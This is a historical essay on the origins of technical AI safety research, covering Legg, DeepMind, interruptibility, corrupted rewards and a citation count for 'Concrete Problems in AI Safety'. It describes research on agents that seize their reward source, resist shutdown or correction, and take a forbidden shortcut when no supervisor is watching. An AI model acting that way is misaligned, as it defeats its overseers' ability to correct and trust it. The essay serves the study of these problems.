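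In an example with only three environments, the shortest programs are 3, 4 and 10 bits long. A specialist that scores 1 in the most complex environment and 0 in the others gets 2^(−10), or about 0.001. A generalist that scores 0.5 in all three gets 0.5 × (1/8 + 1/16 + 1/1024), or about 0.094, which makes it nearly a hundred times as intelligent by this measure. A computer that only plays chess is therefore not very intelligent by the same measure, however well it plays.

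### Why an ideal agent might seize its reward

Such an agent's goal is always to receive a high number. Someone or something in the world has to send that number, so a capable agent could try to take control of the sender.

Suppose an owner rewards a cleaning robot by typing numbers into a keypad. The robot gets 0.8 a minute for cleaning, or it can spend ten minutes trying to seize the keypad. If it succeeds, which has probability p, it gives itself 1 a minute for the rest of its time. If it fails, it gets nothing more. With 100 minutes left, cleaning yields 80 and the attempt yields 90p on average, so the robot should clean unless its chance of success is above 89 per cent. With 20 minutes left, cleaning yields 16 and the attempt at most 10, so the robot should clean however capable it is.

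This agent would behave well while it was weak or its horizon was short, and then behave differently even though its goal hadn't changed. This could happen even if the owner rewarded exactly the behaviour she wanted, because she sent the reward through a physical keypad that the robot could also reach.

Someone who works on this theory can get from the definition of AIXI to a worry about control in a few lines, but Legg didn't do so in the chapter on whether building intelligent machines is a good idea. He mentioned only that Nick Hay, a doctoral student associated with the Singularity Institute, was examining whether AIXI could help in studying safety, and he hoped that more people would take this up. He did use the theory at one point, to argue that a superintelligent machine would have nearly absolute power because it is by definition able to achieve a vast range of goals. That is a reason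 to be careful with such a machine, but it doesn't explain how the machine would go wrong.

Legg had also built small learning systems. He turned some of Hutter's handwritten derivations into a learning rule that sets its own learning rate, which researchers normally tune by hand. He tested it on tasks such as Windy Gridworld, in which a program must reach a goal while a wind pushes it off course. His versions beat two standard methods, Sarsa by a clear margin and Q-learning by a modest one. He did not use these experiments in his argument about danger.

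### From the Vetta Project to the LessWrong interview

In August 2009 Legg criticised the Singularity Institute's strategy on his blog, Vetta Project. *2009 Shane Legg Funding Safe AGI* quotes his impression "from the outside" that the institute considered AGI too dangerous for anything but one centrally coordinated effort towards a provably correct design. He thought that relying on a single, highly constrained project meant almost certain failure. He preferred a kind of venture capital company for AGI, which would back several teams, drop the ones that stalled, and develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team made serious progress, the focus would shift to making its design as safe as possible.

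By 2009 Legg agreed with the institute that safety was important but disagreed about what to do. His plan made sense only if safety work could wait until somebody had a promising design, an idea Yudkowsky meant his reactor analogy to refute.

Legg was less relaxed about this on 31 October, when he spoke to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. Wood (2009) described his final slide in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. By the early 2020s, Legg expected, desktop computers would be as powerful as the supercomputers of 2009, researchers would have powerful algorithms that matched deep belief networks (a type of neural network), and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then be building brain-like systems, and the successful ones would get access to machines a thousand times more powerful still, but there would be no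 practical theory of Friendly AI.

Legg used Yudkowsky's term for the missing safety theory, but the rest of the scenario came from trends in computing and neuroscience. He also had a working example in MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI built by Hutter and several colleagues. Wood reported that it could already learn tic-tac-toe, simple mazes and a version of Pac-Man without anyone programming in how to play well. These were modest achievements, but they would have encouraged someone who already believed in the theory, and perhaps worried them a little.

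Legg's forecasts changed very little over these years:

| Date | Forecast for human-level AI |
|---|---|
| December 2009 | Around 2025 to 2028, with a 90 per cent interval from 2018 to 2036 |
| LessWrong interview, 2011 | 10 per cent chance by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028, 90 per cent by 2050 |
| 31 December 2011 | Mean of 2028 and most likely year 2025 |

Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, reported the earliest of these forecasts and Legg's reasons for it. Legg thought computing power was unlikely to remain the obstacle, and guessed that within ten years developments in deep belief networks and similar methods would produce something able to fill the role of the brain's cortex. Al Fin objected that human intelligence isn't algorithmic, so faster computers and better algorithms might not produce a mind. The forecasts in the table aren't quite consistent, because an interval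 ending in 2036 leaves around a 5 per cent chance of a later date, while the interview leaves 10 per cent for dates after 2050.

The 2011 interview was one of a series in which Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member, sent researchers questions about AI risk. The forecast in it assumes that no global catastrophe halts progress. Kruel also asked how likely badly done AI was to cause human extinction. Legg replied that it depended on the definitions, and that extinction would probably happen eventually, with technology likely to play a part. He said he didn't know how likely extinction was within about a year of human-level AI: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Kruel's question assumed that the AI was badly done, so these numbers are not Legg's overall probability of doom, though people often repeat them as if they were.

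He considered prolonged mass suffering quite unlikely. If a superintelligent machine decided to get rid of humanity, he thought it would do so efficiently.

Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. Yet he doubted that a human-level machine would improve itself to superintelligence unaided. He thought the team that understood it would more likely scale it up first. After that, self-improvement might be very fast, or diminishing returns might make it impossible. Asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before building it, he saw a chicken-and-egg problem. He expected abstract analysis of AGI's safety to be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of how AGI would work. He wanted much more money spent on the risks, but considered the culture of the field a bigger obstacle than funding. He also feared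 that once companies and governments began to worry, they might panic into an arms race.

Asked about warning signs, Legg said we would be getting close to human-level AI when a machine could learn to play a really wide range of games from raw perception and transfer its understanding from one game to another. DeepMind later met part of this test with the Atari-playing network that impressed Russell, which it first presented in December 2013. The network still had to learn each game separately.

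### The founding of DeepMind

The fullest source on the company's early history is Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of Demis Hassabis. Hassabis was a chess prodigy and designed computer games before he took a doctorate in neuroscience. According to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mallaby, Hassabis met Legg at a lecture on AI safety. The more familiar account is that they met at University College London's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, where both were researchers. The two accounts can be reconciled if Hassabis and Legg were already colleagues and discovered their shared interest at the lecture.

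The lecture may have been Legg's Halloween talk, which took place in the same city and year. But Wood's report doesn't mention Hassabis, and Legg may well have spoken about the dangers of AI on other occasions.

Their search for money led them to the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference. According to a review of Mallaby's book on the site Millicosm, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky there, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal. Thiel was a natural person to ask. He had already given the institute more than $100,000, according to Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009), and The New Atlantis (2009) reported that he shared a panel with Yudkowsky at the 2009 Summit.

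Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026) instead credits the investment to Luke Nosek of Thiel's firm, Founders Fund. According to Shortform, Nosek championed DeepMind when most investors considered AI a dead end, and Thiel encouraged such bets by leaving his partners free to make them. The two accounts may both be right, since one concerns an introduction and the other the decision to invest. They suggest that Altman's remark that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funded is true but incomplete.

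The Singularity Institute probably contributed more to DeepMind's funding than one introduction, because it also organised the 2010 Summit, which brought Hassabis and Legg together with Thiel. Both founders spoke there and Thiel was one of the event's best-known supporters, so they might have reached him without the introduction.

None of this can explain why Legg was concerned, because he had published his worries two years earlier and had planned how to fund AGI teams the summer before. The institute gave him access to an investor in 2010. If it also influenced his beliefs, it did so before 2008, through the texts he discussed in his thesis.

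Hassabis's beliefs are harder to date, because most of the evidence comes from later interviews. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was never part of the Singularity crowd but shared its assumption that a "singleton" offered the best chance of safe AI. Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre to finish the work together, as in the Manhattan Project. "Singleton" is Bostrom's word for a world with a single decision-maker at the top, which suggests his influence, though the word may be Mallaby's rather than Hassabis's. The idea of a secluded team also has a source in fiction. As a graduate student, Hassabis had been deeply impressed by *Ender's Game*, a novel where a child prodigy trains a group of young strategists in isolation and saves humanity.

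Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder, seems to have come to the issue differently from the other two. By Millicosm's account, he never believed in the grander visions of superintelligence and preferred practical projects such as better pagers for nurses. But he pressed Google harder than the other founders did for an ethics and safety board, which suggests that people can want oversight of a powerful technology without sharing Legg's expectations about extinction.

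The founders wrote their concern into the contract when Google bought DeepMind in 2014. According to TBPN Digest, the sale terms ruled out weapons applications and required an independent committee to oversee the deployment of AGI. These terms are better evidence of the founders' concern than an interview, since they had something to lose by insisting on them. Hassabis invited Elon Musk to join the committee, and Musk helped found a rival, OpenAI, in 2015. The committee no longer exists, and Mallaby acknowledges that Hassabis has not fully kept the military commitment. Hassabis told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI and failing as its steward.

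### Orseau and the red button

Legg went on to lead DeepMind's safety research. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, a summary of a 2017 profile, mentions a then-recent project on a "big red button" for stopping misbehaving machines. Laurent Orseau, a French computer scientist, worked on it with Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute.

Orseau's background was in the theory of ideal agents. Legg thanked him in his 2008 thesis, and Orseau later answered Kruel's questions for LessWrong while he was still an academic in Paris. In 2011 he and Mark Ring published "Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents", which considered two things that AIXI leaves out. They gave the agent a "delusion box" that lets it rewrite its own inputs, and they made its code part of the world, so that something could damage or alter it. A reward-maximizing agent will use the box to give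 itself the highest possible reward. Under reasonable assumptions it then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because only damage to its code could still reduce its reward. Ring and Orseau found that a knowledge-seeking agent had no reason to use the box, since it learns nothing from inputs it has written itself.

This is a mathematical version of the self-preservation drive that Omohundro described in words. It depends on the agent being completely free to change its inputs, which is a lot to assume of any real machine.

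"Safely Interruptible Agents", which Orseau and Armstrong published in 2016, deals with more ordinary learners. Sarsa and Q-learning, the methods Legg had used in his thesis, both estimate the value of an action as the immediate reward r plus the discounted value of what follows:

Sarsa: r + γQ(s′, a′)

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, b), over all actions b

Sarsa uses the action a′ that the machine actually takes next, while Q-learning uses the best action available. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It can also go outside, which earns nothing, and then earn 1 for bringing in a delivery. On half the days it rains, and the owner overrides the robot and leads it back in, so it earns nothing. If we ignore discounting, Sarsa will learn that going out is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and the robot will stay indoors to avoid being interrupted. Q-learning will value going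 out at 1, because it counts what the robot could have earned if nobody had stopped it, so the interruptions don't change its preferences.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible given enough exploration, and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. They also returned to Hutter's theory and showed how to make an ideal agent safely interruptible in deterministic worlds. Their results show that two nearly identical learning rules can respond very differently to an off switch, and that researchers can find this out from the equations before an accident happens.

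### Leike, Everitt and Krakovna

Before joining Hutter's group at the Australian National University, Jan Leike worked on software verification in Freiburg, where he helped write a tool that proves whether programs will eventually stop. He therefore came to AI safety with more experience of proofs than of neural networks.

His best-known result from that period undermined the theory he was working on. In "Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" (2015), Leike and Hutter examined how the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the shortest program might describe a world where doing anything except sitting still brings zero reward for ever. If AIXI gives that world 99 per cent of the weight, and sitting still earns a steady 0.1, moving is worth at most 0.01 and AIXI will sit still. It will never discover its mistake, because it never tries anything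 else.

Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Legg's thesis cited this as one of the strongest known results for a general-purpose agent. Leike and Hutter showed that every agent has this property across all computable environments, even one that does nothing. The intelligence score Υ also depends on the choice of language. This is a problem for anyone who uses AIXI to predict what real superintelligent machines will do, whether the prediction is reassuring or alarming.

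Leike also worked directly with MIRI, and in 2016 he published a paper with two of its researchers, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, on how agents can reason about other agents as complex as themselves. He then spent some months at the Future of Humanity Institute before moving to DeepMind, where he turned to experiments on training systems from human feedback.

Tom Everitt, another of Hutter's doctoral students, studied whether an agent would rewrite its own goals. In a 2016 paper, he, Hutter and two colleagues found that this depends on which goals the agent uses to evaluate future events. An agent that uses the goals it will have at the time should change its goals to something trivially easy. An agent that uses its present goals should keep them, because a future self with different goals would be worse at achieving the present ones. The second agent avoids the danger of switching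 to trivial goals but poses another, because it will resist when people try to correct it.

The next year Everitt, Krakovna, Orseau, Hutter and Legg published "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel". In their model an agent sees a reward that may differ from the true one. Suppose that of the ten situations with the highest visible reward, nine are truly worth 0.9 and the tenth, which appears to be worth 1, is worth nothing. An agent that maximises visible reward chooses the tenth and gets 0. One that picks at random among the ten gets 0.81 on average. Taylor had developed the idea of choosing at random among good options, instead of taking the apparent best, at MIRI under the name quantilization. It works here because only one of the top ten is corrupt. The five researchers showed that if there is no limit on the corruption, no agent can be sure of doing well.

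Victoria Krakovna studied statistics at Harvard, where she wrote her doctoral thesis on making models, including neural networks, easier for people to interpret. She was also active in the LessWrong community in Boston, and in 2014 she, Tegmark and others founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. She joined DeepMind after finishing her doctorate. Unlike Leike, Everitt and Orseau, she was not trained in the theory of ideal agents, and she was involved with rationalists before she worked professionally on safety.

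### A separate route through mathematics

Three of these four researchers, and Legg himself, had worked on the same small branch of mathematics. This branch was never isolated from the rationalists, although it looks like a route to concern that went through neither essays nor practical experience. By 2008 the Singularity Institute listed a work by Hutter among its core readings. Hutter spoke at the 2009 Summit on the foundations of intelligent agents, and The New Atlantis reported that he spent the first ten minutes on Ockham's razor, induction and Turing machines. Rationalists, like Legg, valued the theory as the only comprehensive mathematical account of superintelligence available, so people who studied it were likely to meet rationalists.

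Knowing the mathematics well does not seem to have been enough to make researchers worry about AI. Jürgen Schmidhuber sat on Legg's thesis committee and developed his own theoretical models from the same background, including a machine that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that this is an improvement. Yet he has repeatedly played down the danger of an AI takeover. Hutter had defined AIXI by the end of the 1990s, and the equations hardly changed afterward, but most of his students' papers on safety date from around 2015, after *Superintelligence* had come out and deep learning had taken off.

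The mathematics had more influence on what these researchers did with their concern. Orseau could have learned from Yudkowsky's essays that a machine might resist being switched off, but to work out that Sarsa learns to avoid interruptions and Q-learning doesn't, he needed the learning rules and the training to turn a vague fear about an agent into a question with a provable answer. Of the four, he also has the best claim to have found the problem itself through mathematics, since he and Ring started from little more than the definition of reward-seeking and derived an agent that deceives itself and guards its own survival.

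## Citations and acknowledgments in the early safety papers

Orseau, Everitt and the other researchers who knew Hutter's theory wrote largely for people who already took superintelligent agents seriously. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published in June 2016, was for everybody else in machine learning. Amodei and colleagues presented AI safety as a problem of accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour caused by specifying the wrong objective, training a system carelessly or making some other mistake in building it.

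"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists 170 references and thanks 29 people. Both lists date from 2016, so hindsight can't have distorted them the way it distorts interviews. Their weakness as evidence is that the researchers compiled them for readers they hoped to persuade.

### A cleaning robot and five problems

Amodei and colleagues used their imaginary office robot to illustrate all five problems:

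- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to get its work done.
- Reward hacking: it covers a mess with something it can't see through.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw away sweet wrappers and keep a phone that somebody dropped, but it can't ask about every object.
- Safe exploration: it experiments with ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
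- Distributional shift: it learned its trade in a factory and uses the same harsh chemicals in the office.

Side effects arise because a designer who rewards only the job has implicitly told the robot that nothing else matters. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for carrying a box across the room and loses 1 for each step. The direct route takes 4 steps and breaks a vase, while the detour takes 6, so the robot earns 6 points if it breaks the vase and 4 if it doesn't. A penalty of more than 2 points for breaking the vase would fix this, but an office is full of things a robot shouldn't break, and nobody can list them all.

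Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a general penalty on changing the world. If the robot loses points for any difference from the starting state, it will try to stop other people from changing things too. It's better to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can also be dangerous, for example if the robot suddenly stops while holding a heavy box. They also considered penalising "empowerment", a measure from information theory of how precisely an agent controls its future. By this measure, a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts for only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not. A robot with this penalty might also smash the vase immediately so that it no longer has the option later.

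They credited an earlier, informal discussion of "low impact agents" to Stuart Armstrong, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) researcher who worked with Orseau. They cited his 2012 text "The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed" without a journal or publisher, and the title sounds like an appeal on a web forum. They also saw a similarity to the frame problem, raised by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes in 1969, which is how to tell a machine what stays the same when it acts without giving it an endless list.

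The idea of reward hacking has more varied sources. Amodei and colleagues called it a generalization of wireheading, in which an agent takes over the source of its own reward. For wireheading they cited Ring and Orseau's delusion box and other work on idealized agents. But they also found the problem in fields that had nothing to do with superintelligence. Economists know it as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for how much bleach it uses can pour bleach down the drain. Software that shows popular advertisements in larger type makes them more popular still, whether or not they are useful. Researchers who used simulated evolution to design a timekeeping circuit got a radio instead, which picked up regular emissions from a nearby PC.

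Scalable oversight concerns objectives that take a lot of effort to check. A person could judge a robot's cleaning well by inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody will do that after each of thousands of practice runs. Amodei and colleagues proposed letting the agent see its true reward on only a small fraction of the runs, while still evaluating it on all of them. The agent would have to learn signs of how well it had done that were easier to check, such as visible dirt, and when to trust them. They noted that their discussion "draws heavily on an informal essay" by Paul Christiano, one of the six co-authors. Robotics researchers had also already trained a model of the reward from direct human feedback.

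"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls safe exploration arguably the most studied of its five problems and refers readers to two surveys. A learning agent must try actions whose results it doesn't know, and common methods do this by choosing at random or by assuming the best about anything unfamiliar. The paper gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. It takes very little knowledge to see that the book is safer. Engineers can also program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but such a rule only works for dangers they have thought of.

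Distributional shift has the longest ancestry, mostly in statistics. One standard method weights each training example x by

p\*(x) / p₀(x)

where p₀(x) is how common such examples were in training and p\*(x) is how common they are in use. Suppose a speech recogniser trained on 90 per cent quiet recordings and 10 per cent noisy ones, and gets 5 per cent of words wrong in quiet recordings and 40 per cent in noisy ones. Its average error on the training mix is 8.5 per cent. If half of real calls are noisy, quiet examples get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and noisy ones a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The estimated error rises to 22.5 per cent. This assumes that a given sound corresponds to the same words in both settings, which nobody can check without transcripts of the new calls. Some of the six had watched speech systems make confident mistakes on noisy recordings, so for this problem they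 had direct experience as well as a literature.

Amodei and colleagues suggested that side effects and reward hacking had received so little study because simple environments contain little for an agent to damage, and because it may take a fairly capable agent to cheat on its reward in a way that does real harm. If this is right, theorists of ideal agents noticed these problems before engineers did because they had assumed a capable agent from the start, while engineers did not yet have one.

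### Five ways to count 170 references

The share of references in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that come from rationalist writing depends on how they are counted. Amodei and colleagues grouped some of them in a paragraph on what they called the "Futurist Community". It cites 11 works, about 6 per cent of the reference list: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, four works they attributed to FHI and five they attributed to MIRI.

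Their sorting wasn't consistent, however. They put two of Armstrong's papers in this paragraph, but cited his 2012 text and his paper with Orseau only elsewhere. They did the same with Daniel Dewey of FHI, whose 2014 paper is in the paragraph and whose 2011 paper isn't. Counting every work with an author from the staff of FHI or MIRI raises the total to 14. (Brief visitors such as Leike don't count as staff here, and anything Russell co-wrote goes in the last row of the table.)

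| Rule | Works | Share of 170 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's chapter and MIRI's papers | 6 | 4% |
| The "Futurist Community" paragraph | 11 | 6% |
| Any work with an author from FHI or MIRI | 14 | 8% |
| The same, plus other posts and papers on the safety of advanced AI | 22 | 13% |
| The same, plus work by Russell's group, an open letter, Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper and two critics of Bostrom | 29 | 17% |

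The count in the top row is closest to rationalist writing in the strict sense, and it would rise to 7 if Armstrong's 2012 text was a forum post. The eight works that bring the total from 14 to 22 include Ring and Orseau's paper, work by Everitt and Hutter, and informal posts about AI safety by two of the six authors. Most of the eight are papers about ideal or very general agents. Their authors often knew the rationalists, but a mathematician could have written these papers without reading any of Yudkowsky's essays.

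The last row is too broad because it includes Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence, whom Amodei and colleagues cited as critics of speculative discussion about superintelligence. A program that searched the list for "superintelligence" would count both citations as signs of Bostrom's influence.

The percentages also depend on how large the other literatures are. This table breaks the citations down by problem, using the rule that gives 22. A work that Amodei and colleagues cited under two problems appears in both rows.

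| Problem | Works cited in its section | Works on the safety of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | 12 | 2 |
| Reward hacking | 26 | 8 |
| Scalable oversight | 10 | 0 |
| Safe exploration | 17 | 0 |
| Distributional shift | 63 | 0 |

Distributional shift accounts for more than a third of the whole list, so the 13 per cent would have been higher if statisticians had written less about it. The share for reward hacking is nearly a third. The zero for scalable oversight is too low, because Christiano's essay is cited in a footnote, which a count of the references under that problem misses. The authors told readers that this footnote mattered more than a dozen references.

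Amodei and colleagues cited MIRI's five papers only in the "Futurist Community" paragraph, near the end, rather than under any of the five problems. There they acknowledged that MIRI had studied some of the same issues but "at a more philosophical level". Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, another of the six, had already written about AI safety in 2015, so the four MIRI papers that date from 2016 can't have started their concern. The citations look more like part of a survey of related work, or a courtesy.

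Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter is different because it was eight years old when cited, and the opening paragraph also cites it, with *Superintelligence*, as a source of concern about the long-term implications of AI. At least one author therefore knew of it, though the citation doesn't show when they read it or whether it persuaded them.

### The 29 people thanked

In their acknowledgments, Amodei and colleagues thanked both famous engineers and people concerned with long-term risk. The engineers included Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Ian Goodfellow, who invented a well-known method for generating images. The four people concerned with long-term risk, who make up 14 per cent of the names, were Toby Ord, Nick Beckstead and Dewey, all current or former FHI staff, and Jessica Taylor of MIRI.

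A looser rule gives a larger share, as it did with the references. Marcello Herreshoff had co-written a 2014 paper with Yudkowsky and Christiano. Holden Karnofsky ran a foundation that funded work on AI risk. Krakovna had been active in the LessWrong community, Legg had accepted a prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch, and Orseau had just finished his paper with Armstrong. Including these five brings the total to 9 of 29, or 31 per cent.

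Amodei and colleagues thanked nine people for "detailed feedback and suggestions" and twenty others for "helpful discussions and comments". The nine included Sutskever, Legg and Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author on the textbook, but nobody on the staff of FHI or MIRI. So the draft's closest readers were mainly machine learning researchers, some of whom were already worried about advanced AI. The list is good evidence of who was in contact with whom by June 2016, but not of who influenced whom, because people also thank colleagues who argued against them.

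### The same rules in four other papers

Four other technical papers from 2016 to 2018 give some idea of whether "Concrete Problems" was typical. Leike and Legg worked on three of them, so the four are not independent. The counts of staff among the people thanked are minimums, because researchers often moved between institutions.

The papers are *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong; *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017); *AI Safety Gridworlds*, by Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017); and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, by Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018). For the 2018 paper, the table covers only the ten works cited in its paragraph on the history of the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting agents to do what their users intend.

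| Paper | References | With an FHI or MIRI author | Plus others on the safety of advanced AI | People thanked | From FHI or MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | 170 | 14 (8%) | 22 (13%) | 29 | 4 |
| Orseau and Armstrong, 2016 | 20 | 3 (15%) | 5 (25%) | 1 by name | See below |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | 45 | 2 (4%) | 2 (4%) | 13 | 1 |
| Leike and colleagues, 2017 | 94 | 10 (11%) | 17 (18%) | 17 | 6 |
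| Leike and colleagues, 2018 | 10 (history only) | 4 | 6 | 38 | 5 |

Orseau and Armstrong also thanked "many people at FHI, MIRI and Google DeepMind" without naming them, so the people they thanked can't be counted. Armstrong listed both FHI and MIRI as his affiliations, and MIRI introduced him as one of its research associates in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016). Counting references would miss that Armstrong was himself part of the rationalist network.

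It also can't show how directly the problem came from that network. Orseau and Armstrong credited the first attempt to Armstrong, who had suggested giving an agent a compensating reward so that it loses no reward when interrupted. They then cited a 2015 paper on corrigibility by Nate Soares, Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, which used the idea to make agents indifferent to later changes in their goals. In his 2017 wiki entry *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky described the subject as the part of corrigibility visible from within machine learning. The references to Armstrong's suggestion and the 2015 paper are only two of twenty, but the paper continues the work they began.

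Orseau and Armstrong cited Bostrom and Omohundro for the fear that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down. They wanted to qualify that argument and offered their own theorem as a counterexample. Half of their references are to safety writing or to papers on Hutter's theory of ideal agents. Orseau had known this literature since early in his career.

### A motive in one sentence

Christiano and colleagues have the lowest share in the table, though their paper tackled a problem that worried Bostrom and Russell. They wanted to train an agent without writing down its objective. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a total reward, R₁ or R₂, and the chance that the person prefers the first clip is

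P = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

If the predicted rewards are 2 and 1, the person should choose the first clip about 73 per cent of the time. When the person's choices differ from the predictions, the network adjusts its rewards, while the agent trains to maximize the predicted reward. With about an hour of human feedback, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

The formula comes from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Elo ratings in chess use a similar idea, with the gap between two players' scores predicting who will win. Most of the other references are to earlier work on learning from human ratings, the algorithms that trained the agent, or the games and simulated robots used for testing. Bostrom is cited in one sentence, with Russell and "Concrete Problems", as a source of recent concern that the objectives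 of learning systems might not match human values.

The biggest reason citation percentages understate influence is probably that an author needs one citation to explain why a problem matters and perhaps forty to explain how the solution works. Christiano and colleagues' reference list could look the same whether Bostrom had persuaded all six authors to change careers or they had added him at the last minute. The second is possible because they also gave an ordinary engineering motive, that nobody knows how to write a reward function for scrambling an egg.

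In AI Safety Gridworlds, some of the most direct contributions appear only in the acknowledgments. Leike and colleagues built small grid worlds in which an agent sees one score while a hidden score measures what the designers wanted. In one world, the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the runs. Both learning methods they tested took the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent. Leike and colleagues developed this world with Max Harms and others at MIRI. Another world, in which the agent can alter its own observations instead of watering tomatoes, came from a suggestion by Ord.

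### Reasons to leave a source out

Authors may also omit sources that would damage their credibility. Amodei and colleagues had a clear motive to do so, since they thought extreme scenarios invited speculation and were writing for peers who might dismiss anything that sounded like science fiction. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the post that launched the paper, Olah (2016) described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative" and wanted to ground concerns in real machine learning research. Chris Olah was one of the paper's six authors, so the post was their own account of how their work differed from what came before.

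They cited Yudkowsky in the first paragraph, so it is hard to argue that they hid him. If they left anything out, it was more likely forum posts and blog discussions, which researchers seldom cite anyway. An author could have produced the same six strictly rationalist references after years of reading LessWrong or without ever opening it.

The desire to keep a distance from the rationalists didn't last, or at least not everyone shared it. In 2018 Leike and colleagues were open about a rationalist origin for the alignment problem. Their history of it started with Asimov's robot stories and went on to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, whom they called philosophers. They credited the first formal treatment to Dewey's 2011 paper. For the danger that an agent might create further agents with goals of their own, they cited an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky contributed to heavily.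 But they looked to machine learning for the answer, and recommended reading MIRI's mathematical results more as "intuition pumps" than as direct solutions.

Researchers tend to cite the most recent convenient statement of an idea, so its origin gets lost even when they mean to give credit. In "Concrete Problems" (2016), Amodei and colleagues credited Armstrong's 2012 text with an earlier discussion of side effects. A year later, Leike and colleagues introduced the same problem in their gridworlds paper and credited "Concrete Problems". They cited newer work by Armstrong on low-impact agents, but not the 2012 text. A student who learned about side effects from the gridworlds paper would have traced the idea to the six machine learning researchers who wrote "Concrete Problems", and would have had to read that paper's references too to find Armstrong's request for help.

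## The six authors of Concrete Problems in AI Safety

When "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out in June 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and John Schulman worked at OpenAI. Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano were doctoral students at Stanford and Berkeley, respectively. Amodei, Steinhardt and Christiano had been discussing AI risk with rationalists for years by then. It is much harder to say how the other three became interested.

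### Amodei's account in August 2016

Amodei trained as a physicist. His sister Daniela remembers that he first became interested in AI at college, after reading *The Singularity Is Near* by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. For his doctorate at Princeton he applied models from statistical physics to the brain. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin 2017), he said he had wanted to understand intelligence by understanding the brain. By the end of a short postdoc, AI was working much better than when he started, and he decided he would learn more by building parts of an intelligence than by "studying the messiness of the brain". He went to the Chinese internet company Baidu, where he helped lead work on the speech recogniser Deep Speech 2. He then moved to Google, and in the summer of 2016 to OpenAI.

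That August Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, asked Amodei how he had become interested in AI safety. Conn (2016) published the answer in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*. Amodei began with speech recognition, where a system trained on unaccented American speech with no background noise could be almost as good as a person, yet do terribly on an accent or a noisy recording. His impression grew stronger at Google, whose photo software labelled black people as gorillas. He had become interested in reinforcement learning in the past year, because a machine that controls a robot, a car or a data centre's power supply can do physical damage, often in mundane ways. He added that the systems were advancing quickly and that more powerful ones would raise the stakes.

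He brought up Bostrom and Yudkowsky only in his next answer, which was about the paper. He had known their work for a while and found it "quite thought provoking". But he thought researchers studying how learning systems go wrong should, for now, stick to the kind that people were already building. He had also found technical literature on the subject, scattered across fields that had little to do with each other. He wanted the paper to fill the gap between that literature and Bostrom and Yudkowsky's work.

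On this account, Amodei's concern came more from direct experience than from reading. His examples fit only part of the paper, though. A speech recogniser that fails on Indian accents has a good objective, getting the words right, but its training recordings were too narrow. The photo software had the same problem. Both are cases of distributional shift. None of his first-hand examples involved a machine pursuing the wrong objective, which is what Yudkowsky and Bostrom feared most and what the paper covers under side effects and reward hacking. For those problems he relied on the imaginary cleaning robot.

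### An argument with Yudkowsky in 2013

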